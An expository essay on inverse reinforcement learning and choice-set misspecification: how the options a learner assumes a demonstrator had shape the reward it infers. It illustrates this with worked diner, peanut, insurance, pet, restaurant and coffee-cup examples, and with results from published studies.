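# What a demonstration implies about alternatives the demonstrator never considered

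## How one demonstration becomes many comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Researchers took up the problem because many tasks are easier for people to show than to score. For example, a taxi driver can take a good route across town without being able to say how many seconds a left turn adds.

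The behaviour is usually a demonstration, which a person produces to show how to do a task. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, written as a sequence of states and actions. A reward function gives each trajectory a number, often by weighting features, which are measurable properties such as the length of a route or the tilt of a cup. Learning the reward function then means learning the weights. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) apply reward learning to language models. They treat writing a text piece by piece as a decision process that lacks only a reward, which developers have to build from human data.

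Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment. These inputs don't include a record of the alternatives the agent considered and rejected. But behaviour is informative about goals only when compared with some set of alternatives. For example, walking down a corridor without doors doesn't show that someone prefers the far end. Since nobody observed the alternatives, the designer has to assume them, typically by including everything the model of the environment allows.

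### The demonstration as a list of inequalities

Suppose first that the person showed the best trajectory there was. Call the demonstration $d$, the reward function $r$, and the choice set $C$, meaning the options from which the learner takes the demonstrator to have chosen. Then

$$r(d) \ge r(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

The constraint reading produces one inequality for every option the person did not show. A robot that can move in four directions and takes ten steps has $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves, so a single demonstration turns into 1,048,575 comparisons, though the person probably made very few of them.

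In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) is optimal. Too many reward functions qualify. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because all trajectories tie. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the expert's policy beats the second-best policy by the widest margin.

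Imperfect demonstrators cause a different difficulty. If a driver misses a turn, her true reward function violates an inequality, and the learner rejects it. Ziebart and colleagues note that often no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, either because the person made a mistake or because the planner's model leaves out part of what the person was responding to.

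### The demonstration as a noisy choice

The usual remedy is to let the person make mistakes, and to make bad mistakes rarer than small ones. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that she picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(d \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(d))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing this demonstration if $r$ were her reward function and $C$ her options. The exponential turns a difference in reward into a ratio of probabilities, so an option one unit better is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely. The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, measures how reliably she picks better options. She picks at random when $\beta$ is zero, but as it grows she almost always picks the best option, and the formula reduces to the inequalities above. The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, runs over every assumed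 option and makes the probabilities add up to one.

To get from there to a belief about rewards, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid d, C) \propto P(d \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the belief in $r$ before the demonstration. For each candidate $r$, the learner multiplies $P(r)$ by the probability under $r$ of what the person did, then rescales the results so that the beliefs sum to one.

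Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the numerator makes the role of the unchosen options easier to see:

$$P(d \mid r, C) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq d} \exp\big(\beta\,[r(c) - r(d)]\big)}$$

Each option the person did not take affects the inference only through its own term, whose size depends only on how $r$ scores that option relative to the demonstration $d$. An option that scores far below $d$ adds almost nothing, while one that scores far above $d$ adds a great deal and makes $r a poor explanation of the person's choice. Someone has to decide which options are in $C$, and that decision affects how well $r$ appears to explain the demonstration.

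### Soup, salad and perhaps steak

A diner orders soup, and an observer considers two hypotheses about her tastes, that she likes meat or that she avoids it. Under both hypotheses, soup is worth 2 to her and salad is worth 1, but steak is worth 3 if she likes meat and 0 if she avoids it. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the prior be even. The entries below are the exponentials of these values, followed by the two possible normalisers.

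| Hypothesis | Soup | Salad | Steak | Sum without steak | Sum with steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes meat | 7.39 | 2.72 | 20.09 | 10.11 | 30.19 |
| She avoids meat | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 10.11 | 11.11 |

If the menu had only soup and salad, the probability of her ordering soup is 7.39/10.11, or 0.731, under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 50:50. If the menu also had steak, the probability is 0.245 under the first hypothesis and 0.665 under the second. The probability that she avoids meat then rises to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245), or 0.73. Soup has the same value under both hypotheses, so the shift comes entirely from steak, which she did not order.

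With steak on the menu, the constraint reading rules out the first hypothesis, that she likes meat, because soup's reward of 2 would have to be at least steak's 3. The observer becomes certain that she avoids meat. The Boltzmann model approaches that certainty as $\beta$ rises. In this example the odds that she avoids meat are $e^{\beta}$ to 1, which gives a belief of 0.88 at $\beta$ = 2 and 0.99 at $\beta$ = 5. The Boltzmann model also handles the all-zero reward better. A diner who is indifferent among the three dishes satisfies every inequality, so constraints can never rule out indifference. In the Boltzmann model, such a diner orders soup one time in three, which makes indifference a worse explanation of the order than avoiding meat, but a better one than liking it.

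Now suppose the kitchen has run out of steak and the waiter has told her so, but the observer has only the printed menu. She chooses between soup and salad, while the observer assumes she could also have ordered steak. Each order of soup or salad multiplies the observer's odds on "avoids meat" by 2.72, because each of those dishes is worth the same under both hypotheses. After five visits, the observer's belief that she avoids meat reaches 0.99 whichever of the two she ordered, even if she loves steak, so the extra data makes the observer more confident but no more accurate.

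A related problem arises in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which first proves its guarantees for an expert who follows the noisy-choice rule exactly, then relaxes that to an expert whose behaviour fits some nearby reward function instead of the true one. The gap between the two reward functions carries over into what the learner infers, and no number of demonstrations removes it. The real options can differ from the assumed ones in ways other than a sold-out steak, but a wrong normaliser has the same mathematical effect in each case.

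### Options on the table and options in the head

The waiter could have asked her directly, "Soup or steak?" If she says soup, that answer has probability 0.269 under the first hypothesis and 0.881 under the second, and his belief that she avoids meat rises to 0.77. If he had asked "Soup or salad?", he would have learned nothing from the same answer. The alternative matters as much here as it did when she ordered from the menu, but this time the waiter knows what it was because he named it.

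(The figure is 0.77 and not 0.73 because one choice among three is not equivalent to two separate pairwise answers. In the single choice, salad and steak share a denominator.)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general framework on this. They interpret any behaviour that carries information about a reward as an approximately rational choice. To use that behaviour, a designer has to specify the choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories, because the reward function scores only trajectories. In a comparison the choice set is the two trajectories shown, but in a demonstration it is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues take it to be all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated.

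Their off-switch example shows what the grounding function is for. A person watching a robot can press the switch or do nothing. The grounding function maps pressing the switch to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing to whatever the robot was about to do. A press is therefore a comparison between those two trajectories, and the same Boltzmann formula applies, with two terms in the normaliser.

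The paper also uses a small grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug to a goal. The unknown reward weights are for walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that stays off the rug. This comparison rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal because both paths reach it. A demonstration also rules out reward functions that make the goal bad and those that favour getting the rug dirty. It does so only because the assumed alternatives include paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the rug's edge. If those paths were removed from the set, the same demonstration would no longer rule out these additional reward functions.

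The implicit set lets the learner benefit from the person's search over options that no one could list and show to her. But no one observes the set, so "we may get it wrong", as Jeon and colleagues write, and the inference about the reward may suffer.

### Why an exponential

Many choice rules make better options more likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule in particular with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The derivation has three steps.

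1. Suppose that the person's reward, averaged over her choices, falls short of the best available by some amount $\epsilon$.
2. Among all the probability distributions over the choice set with exactly that shortfall, take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most spread-out one. This adds no further assumption about which mistakes she makes.
3. By a standard result on maximum entropy, that distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, and each value of $\epsilon$ fixes one value of $\beta$.

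A smaller shortfall means a larger $\beta$. $\beta$ is infinite when there is no shortfall, zero when the shortfall equals that of a purely random chooser, and negative when the shortfall is larger still. For the diner with steak on the menu, $\beta$ = 1 means that her choice falls short of her favourite dish by about 0.42 of a unit on average.

The second step is a policy for modelling under ignorance, so it gives no reason to believe that human errors have no pattern, and they often have one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's preferences between answers. It describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human choice there, and objects that the model attributes every departure from the reward to uniform noise, leaving no room for systematic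 bias. The derivation also depends on the choice set from the first step, because "the best available" means the best in $C$. If steak has run out, a meat-lover who orders soup has made no mistake, but scoring her against the printed menu would put her choice a full unit below the best.

An older justification comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom relating choices from a large menu to choices from a smaller one inside it. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state it in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, the probability of choosing $a$ from a menu $M$ equals the probability that the choice from $M$ is in a smaller menu $M'$ within $M$ that contains $a$, times the probability of choosing $a$ from $M'$. The meat-loving diner's choices satisfy this axiom. She chooses soup or salad 33.5% of the time when offered all three dishes, and soup 73.1% of the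 time when offered only those two. The product is 24.5%, which is her probability of ordering soup from the full menu.

When all menus are available and every option has some chance of being the choice, the axiom implies that each option has a positive value $v$, and that people choose it with probability $v$ divided by the sum of the values on the menu. Write $v$ as the exponential of a utility and the Boltzmann form appears. It follows that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is on offer, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It becomes implausible when some of the options are near-copies of one another.)

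Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a short argument for the exponential form. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on the difference in their rewards, through some increasing function $\psi$. Among three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. Hence $\psi(x)\,\psi(y) = \psi(x+y)$, and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. The argument does not determine $\beta$, because choices let us infer only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the reward.

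The argument also needs at least three options. Pitis notes that with only two, Luce's axiom is trivially satisfied and does not single out the exponential. The axiom therefore doesn't constrain an isolated pairwise comparison, but it considerably constrains a demonstration, where there are thousands or millions of unlisted options.

The word "irrelevant" can mislead here. Adding steak to the menu doesn't change the ratio of soup to salad under any hypothesis about the diner, but it does affect how we judge between the hypotheses, as the jump from 0.50 to 0.73 showed.

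### From choice theory to taxi routes

Ng and Russell's paper used the constraint reading. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the probabilistic one in 2007. They treated an expert's actions as evidence and updated a prior over reward functions, arguing that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single answer. In their opening example, the same behaviour is consistent with a high reward at any one of three different states. Their model treats each action as a separate choice. It multiplies the total reward the expert could expect from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards by a confidence parameter, which plays the part of $\beta$. The action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that product. They showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case, which returns the most probable reward function when the expert's policy is optimal and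 fully specified and the prior is Laplacian, favouring rewards close to zero.

In Ramachandran and Amir's derivation, each action's probability has its own normaliser, a sum that includes the unchosen options. The posterior they print folds all the normalisers into one overall constant, which their sampling method can then ignore. This is legitimate only if the normaliser has the same value under every reward function, but for the diner it is 30.19 under one hypothesis and 11.11 under the other. Without it, the two hypotheses tie on her order of soup whether or not steak was on the menu. Jeon and colleagues, who cite the 2007 model as an exact instance of their formalism, keep the sum in the denominator.

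A year later Ziebart and colleagues moved the choice from single actions to whole paths. They started from Pieter Abbeel and Ng's earlier proposal that a learner should match the demonstrator's average total of each feature, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over paths match these totals, so they chose the one with maximum entropy. It makes each path's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the Boltzmann formula again with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with a baseline, which is the expected totals under the current model across all its assumed paths, including those nobody drove. It then moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrated totals minus the baseline.

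The probability of a path depends on whether a model assigns probabilities to whole paths or to each action in turn. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and divide later. Assigning probabilities to whole paths gives each route a third. Assigning them action by action gives a half to the route that splits off at once and a quarter to each of the other two. The action-level probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, although the routes are the same.

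Their test used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination. Its most likely path matched at least 90% of the real route's distance in 53.0% of cases. The figure was 50.8% for the best variant of the action-by-action model and 43.1% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route.

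Even in that study, the normaliser did not sum over every path the drivers could have taken. Ziebart and colleagues used "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths", because this was much faster and reduced the number of routes that go round in circles. Later methods replaced the sum with approximations, some by sampling trajectories and others by expanding the reward around the demonstration, so the choice of algorithm partly determines which alternatives count. Restricting the paths did little harm to the predictions of taxi routes. A wrong set of alternatives would distort the learned reward, but the test did not measure whether that reward matched what the drivers cared about.

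## An option the demonstrator did not notice

A shopper buys peanuts in a bright, expensive packet without noticing the cheaper packet next to it, which has dull packaging and more peanuts. A robot watching her assumes she looked at both, and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce choice-set misspecification, a mismatch between the options a person chose from and those the learner assumes they had.

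If the robot had known she saw only one packet, it would have learned nothing from the purchase. Suppose the cheap packet is worth 3 to her and the flashy one 1, and the robot considers only two hypotheses, her true values and the same values with their signs reversed. With $\beta$ = 1 and an even prior, its belief in her true values should stay at 0.5. If it assumes she saw both packets, that belief falls to 0.12.

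### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues leave out cases where the human does something outside the robot's assumed set of options. In those cases, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe default. They label each remaining case with a letter and a digit. The digit is 1 if the assumed set is smaller than the true one, 2 if it is larger, and 3 if the sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks. The letter is A if the best option across both sets was open to the human, and B if only the assumed set contains it. B1 cannot occur, because a robot that assumes only some of the human's options cannot include one the human lacked. The peanut shopper is an example of B2.

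The classes were tested in simulation on four 20 by 20 grids. The robot starts in the upper-left corner and moves one square at a time, diagonals included, until it reaches a goal in the lower-right corner or has taken 35 steps. The true reward depends on how much lava the path crosses, whether it reaches the goal, and a penalty for each step. The robot knows the weight on reaching the goal but has to infer the other two weights.

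For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every path that would be best under at least one candidate reward function, and drew the two choice sets at random from that collection. They used six pairs per class on each grid, for 24 cases per class. The simulated human always showed the best path in her set. The robot then applied the Boltzmann formula twice, once with her true set and once with the wrong one, and planned a path from each resulting belief. Regret is the true reward of the path planned with the right set minus that of the path planned with the wrong set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

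| Class | Assumed set | Best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Open to the human | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger | Open to the human | -0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Open to the human | -0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger | Not open to her | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Overlapping | Not open to her | 2.059 | 6.38 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to the quality of the robot's plan. The mean for B3 is high because a few cases had very high regret. The worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of the class's total. With only 24 cases, the B3 mean has a standard error of about 1.3, so its exact size is unreliable. The maximum regret in each class is more informative, since it was only 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2.

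The wrong set also tended to make the robot too sure of its conclusions in A1 and A3, and not sure enough in A2 and B2. This is odd, because under the constraint reading adding an alternative can only eliminate reward functions, so a robot that assumes too few options should be less certain. The paper doesn't explain the result.

### How the robot learns the opposite

The inference goes most wrong when the demonstration is the worst option in the assumed set, because the robot then gets every comparison backwards. This can't happen in the A classes, where the human took the best option there was. It can't happen in B2 either, because the robot adds options to hers but keeps the ones she rejected, which were worse than her choice. It can happen in B3, where the assumed set can leave out everything she rejected and contain only her own path and better ones.

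Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a human who has two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. In their B2 version, the robot's set contains both of her paths and some shorter ones that cross just as much lava. The robot correctly infers that she dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that she likes long paths. In the B3 version, her path is the longest in the robot's set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that she wants more of both when she actually wants less of both.

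The argument that only B3 allows a full reversal requires the human in B2 to have had at least two options, a condition the paper states in passing. The peanut shopper is a B2 case but had only one option. Her packet is the worst in the robot's set, and the robot gets her tastes backwards.

Suppose she also noticed and rejected a small packet worth 0 to her. If the robot correctly assumes she chose between the flashy and small packets, its belief in her true values is 0.73. If it wrongly adds the cheap packet (B2), the belief is 0.31. If it also leaves out the small one (B3), the belief is 0.12. Including the rejected packet reduces the error, but the robot still favours the wrong hypothesis. A rejected packet almost as good as the flashy one would help even less.

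The random choice sets in the main experiment don't represent any particular human failing, so Freedman and colleagues built a fifth grid to model one. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a path has to end. The simulated human therefore considers only paths that end at the goal, while the robot treats the goal as one feature among several. The only path she misses avoids the lava altogether but doesn't end at the goal, so she has to show a long path through lava. The robot infers that she rejected the safe path, and its regret is 0.666, about three times the B2 average. A single unnoticed option can therefore cause this much regret, though we can't tell from one hand-built grid how common such cases are.

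### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions misspecification has no cost on average. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two choice sets, and let $c_X$ and $c_Y$ be what the human would pick from each. Write $R(Y, c_X)$ for the true reward the robot earns when it sees $c_X$ and assumes the set was $Y$. If the true set is $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, then

$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c_X) - R(Y, c_X).$$

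If we swap the sets, the regret is $R(Y, c_Y) - R(X, c_Y)$. Suppose the human would pick the same option from either set, so $c_X = c_Y$. The two regrets are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

Most of the work is done by the premise that $c_X = c_Y$.

It fails for the peanut shopper, who would have bought the cheap packet if she had seen both. It also fails in every B case, because the robot's set contains an option she would have preferred to the one she took. It holds in the A classes, where seeing the options she overlooked would not have changed her choice.

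The other condition, that both arrangements are equally likely, is also hard to meet. A designer who includes everything the model of the environment allows will nearly always assume too many options, so there are few opposite errors to cancel these out. Even where the theorem applies, individual cases can go badly. Regret in A3 ranged from -1.1 to 1.2. The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, which suggests that the A2 cases are the A1 cases with the sets exchanged. If so, the results illustrate the theorem but don't test it. Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards large assumed sets, but acknowledge that random sets are not a realistic model of what people overlook.

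People can also overlook features. A shopper may see both packets and never check the price. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models limited attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is low when the person's behaviour reflects that feature unreliably. A low coefficient on price makes the purchase weak evidence of how much the shopper cares about price, without removing the cheap packet from the set of options. But if the coefficient multiplies the feature's weight, behaviour alone can't distinguish a shopper who didn't notice the price from one who didn't care about it. The robot also describes the preferences it has inferred to the person in words.

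### What insurance buyers reveal

Economists face the same problem when they infer tastes from purchases. They rarely observe a buyer's consideration set, meaning the options she actually weighs. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only that this set has some minimum size, and work out which preferences remain possible.

Barseghyan and colleagues studied 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance from one company for the first time between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Lower deductibles had higher premiums, so the choice is evidence about the household's risk aversion. The researchers assume that every household considered at least three of the five deductibles.

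It follows that each household chose one of its three best deductibles. To end up with its fourth-best, it would have had to overlook all three better ones, which would leave at most two to consider. In general, with $n$ options and a minimum of $\kappa$ considered, the choice is among the best $n - \kappa + 1$. For any group $K$ of options,

$$P(\text{choice is in } K) \le P(\text{at least one of the best } n-\kappa+1 \text{ is in } K).$$

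The left side of each inequality comes from the data, and the right side comes from a proposed distribution of risk aversion. For example, if 65% of households chose the $500 deductible, the proposed distribution must place it among the three best options for at least 65% of them. Barseghyan and colleagues keep every distribution that satisfies all such inequalities across the different prices and accident risks that households faced. These are exactly the distributions that could have produced the data under some pattern of overlooked options. The method allows cautious households to overlook different deductibles than bold ones do.

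The result is a risk premium, the amount a household would pay on top of the expected loss of $100 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. At average risk aversion, its 95% confidence interval runs from $62 to $307. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

Purchases of the $200 deductible are the clearest sign that households did not compare every option. Moving from $100 to $200 saved the same amount in premiums as moving from $200 to $250. If a risk-neutral household thinks that saving is worth $100 of extra exposure, it should accept another $50 of exposure for the same saving. If it doesn't, it should stay at $100. Almost the same reasoning applies to households with reasonable levels of risk aversion, so $200 is practically never the best choice. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.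 A learner that assumed households compared every option would find hardly any level of risk aversion that explains those purchases, but they are easy to explain if the households never considered the better neighbouring deductible.

Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five deductibles. This estimate also assumes that the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion. The $200 puzzle is only part of the evidence, since just 16.7% of households chose a deductible that was never their best option. The rest comes from comparisons in which the group with lower premiums and higher accident risk bought more of the high deductibles, the opposite of the expected pattern.

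Random error could also account for some of these choices. When Barseghyan and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion hardly changed. At 50%, the range effectively allowed for nobody being averse to risk. A learner that allows for both overlooked options and frequent mistakes may therefore be able to infer little about the demonstrator's preferences.

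Making so few assumptions leaves a wide range of estimates. Barseghyan and colleagues also fitted two models that specify how options drop out of consideration. In one, each household's set is drawn uniformly at random, and the average risk premium is $115 to $117, though the data reject this model. In the other, each deductible has its own chance of entering the set, and the average is $211 to $216. These intervals are narrow but $94 apart, so most of their apparent precision comes from the assumptions. A robot that has to act on one reward function would still need some rule for choosing within the wider range.

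The bounds also widen when the minimum size is small compared with the number of options. For the robot with 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves, if we assume that the demonstrator considered at least three, we can conclude only that her choice was among the best 1,048,574. To infer much from demonstrations, the method needs a stronger assumption in place of the minimum size.

For some purposes, an analyst doesn't need to know what people considered. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, ask how much money would compensate consumers for a price change. Suppose one product's price rises by $10. The share of consumers who need more than $4 in compensation is the share who would still buy the product if its price and their incomes both rose by $4. An analyst can estimate that share from demand data without knowing whether the other consumers dislike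 the product or have never heard of it.

The result holds as long as consideration sets stay the same when prices change. If higher prices push products out of consideration, as when online shoppers filter by price, the same calculation gives only a bound. Bhattacharya and Martin also show that any stable model with overlooked products has an equivalent in which consumers consider everything and rank the overlooked products last. As long as the peanut shopper overlooks the cheap packet, she behaves like someone who dislikes it. But a robot that shops for her can see the whole shelf, so it needs to know whether she dislikes the cheap packet or hasn't noticed it.

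### When the options depend on taste

Even a complete record of the options people saw can mislead if those options depended on their preferences. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three-quarters of the time. Nobody's choice between cats and dogs changes when fish are available, but cat people see fish among the options only a quarter of the time, and dog people see them three-quarters of the time.

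In the whole population, 62.5% would choose a dog whether or not fish were on offer. But in the data, people choose dogs 50% of the time without fish and 70% of the time with fish, because the people who see fish mostly prefer dogs. An analyst who ignores this would conclude that fish make dogs more attractive.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can generate any pattern of choice probabilities, even if everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with fixed tastes. They assign each choice set its own type of person, with tastes that produce the observed choices, and assume that nobody else sees that set. Without information about the people choosing, no amount of choice data can show whether the options influenced one another or different people saw different options.

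A well-known survey of commuters in San Francisco shows signs of the problem. Of the people who did not have cycling as an option, 72% drove to work alone, compared with 83% of those who did. It is hard to see why the option of cycling would make driving more attractive. The survey's choice sets came from facts about the respondents, such as whether they lived within four miles of work or owned a car. Once a model included the respondents' characteristics, letting options influence one another no longer improved its fit significantly.

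Tomlinson and colleagues applied a correction from causal inference to hotel bookings on Expedia. They estimated how likely each customer was to see the hotels on her list, given details such as the size of her party, and gave more weight to bookings from unlikely lists. This considerably reduced the estimated dislike of high prices. The result makes sense if Expedia already shows people hotels that suit them, since price is then one of the few remaining reasons to prefer one over another. A learner that ignored how Expedia chose the hotels on each list would overestimate how much these customers care about price.

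The correction works only if the recorded details capture whatever links a customer's tastes to her list, and every customer has some chance of getting every list. The first condition is plausible when an algorithm builds the lists from known data, but much less so when people browse for themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues also had no bookings from randomly chosen lists to check the corrected estimates against.

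Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how much an analyst can learn without any data about the customers. In one example, half the users of a delivery platform prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and the other half prefer a pizzeria. The platform also shows some users, mainly sushi lovers, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Aki gets 90% of orders when the expensive restaurant is listed and 10% when it isn't, as if the expensive restaurant made Aki more appealing.

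Each list reaches half the users, so 5% of all users chose Aki from the short list and 45% chose it from the long list. All of them prefer Aki to the pizzeria and everyone else prefers the pizzeria, so exactly 50% would choose Aki if everyone saw the short list. If everyone saw the long list, the share would be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who chose Aki from the short list never saw the expensive restaurant and might have preferred it. Adding that restaurant therefore can't have increased Aki's share. Wang's bounds don't depend on how the platform assigns lists, but they require a record of every list and assume that users look at everything on it.

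## A user who cannot hold the cup level

Unlike the peanut shopper, who would have bought the cheap packet if she had noticed it, some people know which option is best but can't carry it out. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. An expert can coordinate the arm's joints well enough to keep the cup upright, but this user is a beginner, and her best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes she could have steered the arm along any path it can physically follow, it will compare her attempt with paths that spill nothing and conclude that she meant to spill.

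Holding the cup level is outside the user's choice set as Jeon and colleagues define it, but the designer usually knows the robot's limits and not the user's.

### From 0.73 to 0.12

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that she wants none of the coffee spilled or that she wants all of it spilled. The reward is the fraction spilled, with a negative sign under the first hypothesis and a positive sign under the second. Let $\beta$ = 4, and suppose the two hypotheses have equal prior probability. In reality she can spill either 75% or 100% of the coffee.

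If she wants none spilled, spilling 75% is better than spilling 100% by 0.25. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives 1, so the probability of her demonstration is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.731. If she wants all of it spilled, the probability is 0.269. A robot that knows her real options therefore assigns a probability of 0.73 to her wanting none spilled. The other rows add options that she doesn't have.

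| Assumed options (share spilled) | Probability of 75% if she wants none spilled | Probability of 75% if she wants all spilled | Belief in "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 100% | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.73 |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.27 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.032 | 0.234 | 0.12 |

When the assumed options are evenly spaced, the odds on "none" against "all" simplify to

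$$\exp\big(2\beta\,(m - 0.75)\big),$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the assumed range. The robot favours "none" if she spilled less than the midpoint, and "all" if she spilled more. The number of options doesn't matter. If the robot assumed 101 options, one for each percentage from 0 to 100, its belief would still be 0.12. The damage comes from extending the range towards a level cup, which moves the midpoint below what she spilled.

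Repetition makes this worse. After five identical demonstrations, the robot with the right options assigns "none" a probability of 0.99, while the robot that assumes the full range assigns it about 0.00005. The robot that adds only the 50% option stays at 0.50 however often she tries.

Calculating the normaliser more accurately wouldn't help either. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) compares ways to approximate it when there are too many trajectories to add up. One approach ignores the normaliser. In the paper's cup example, a robot using this approach always learns to hold the cup vertically as $\beta$ grows, even if the person wants it horizontal. Another replaces the sum with its largest term, which for the spilled coffee gives exactly the same four beliefs as the table. A third samples trajectories at random and gets closer to the true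 sum as the number of samples increases, but it requires the set of possible trajectories. If that set is wrong, more samples only bring the robot closer to 0.12.

Suppose the robot adds a third hypothesis, that the user wants exactly 75% spilled, with a reward that falls in proportion to the distance from 75%. If it assumes the full range, it assigns probability 0.66 to this hypothesis, 0.30 to her wanting it all spilled and 0.04 to her wanting none spilled. It therefore learns to reproduce her demonstration, which is the failure Jonnavittula and Losey attribute to existing methods.

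With her real options, "none" and "exactly 75%" tie at 0.42 each. More demonstrations cannot separate them, because both make 75% better than 100% by the same amount. So even a robot that knows what she can do cannot infer from her demonstrations alone that she wants a level cup. In Jonnavittula and Losey's experiments, the form of the reward function supplies some of the missing information, because it is a weighted sum of known features. A weight on the amount spilled can favour more spilling or less, but not one particular amount.

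### Two ways to get the options wrong

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots will inevitably misjudge what people can do, so designers should choose the safer error. Their proofs assume that the human is perfectly rational and always shows the best trajectory she can, that the set of trajectories the robot thinks she can produce includes her demonstration, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Under these assumptions, each candidate reward function gives her demonstration a probability of either one or zero.

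Under these assumptions, an extra option can only eliminate reward functions. A robot that overestimates her abilities keeps the same reward functions as a robot that knows her real options, or fewer, and Jonnavittula and Losey call it risk-seeking. A robot that underestimates her keeps the same ones or more, and they call it risk-averse. They measure risk by comparing the entropy of the robot's belief with that of the robot that knows her options, where lower entropy means more confidence. (This needs a fairly even prior. If a robot is 90% sure of one reward function and an extra option eliminates it, the robot may end up less sure than it began.)

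If the assumed set contains something the user would have preferred but couldn't do, the robot eliminates her true reward function and may become certain of a wrong one. A robot that underestimates what she can do never eliminates her true reward function. At worst, its assumed set contains only her demonstration, so every reward function explains the demonstration equally well and the robot learns nothing.

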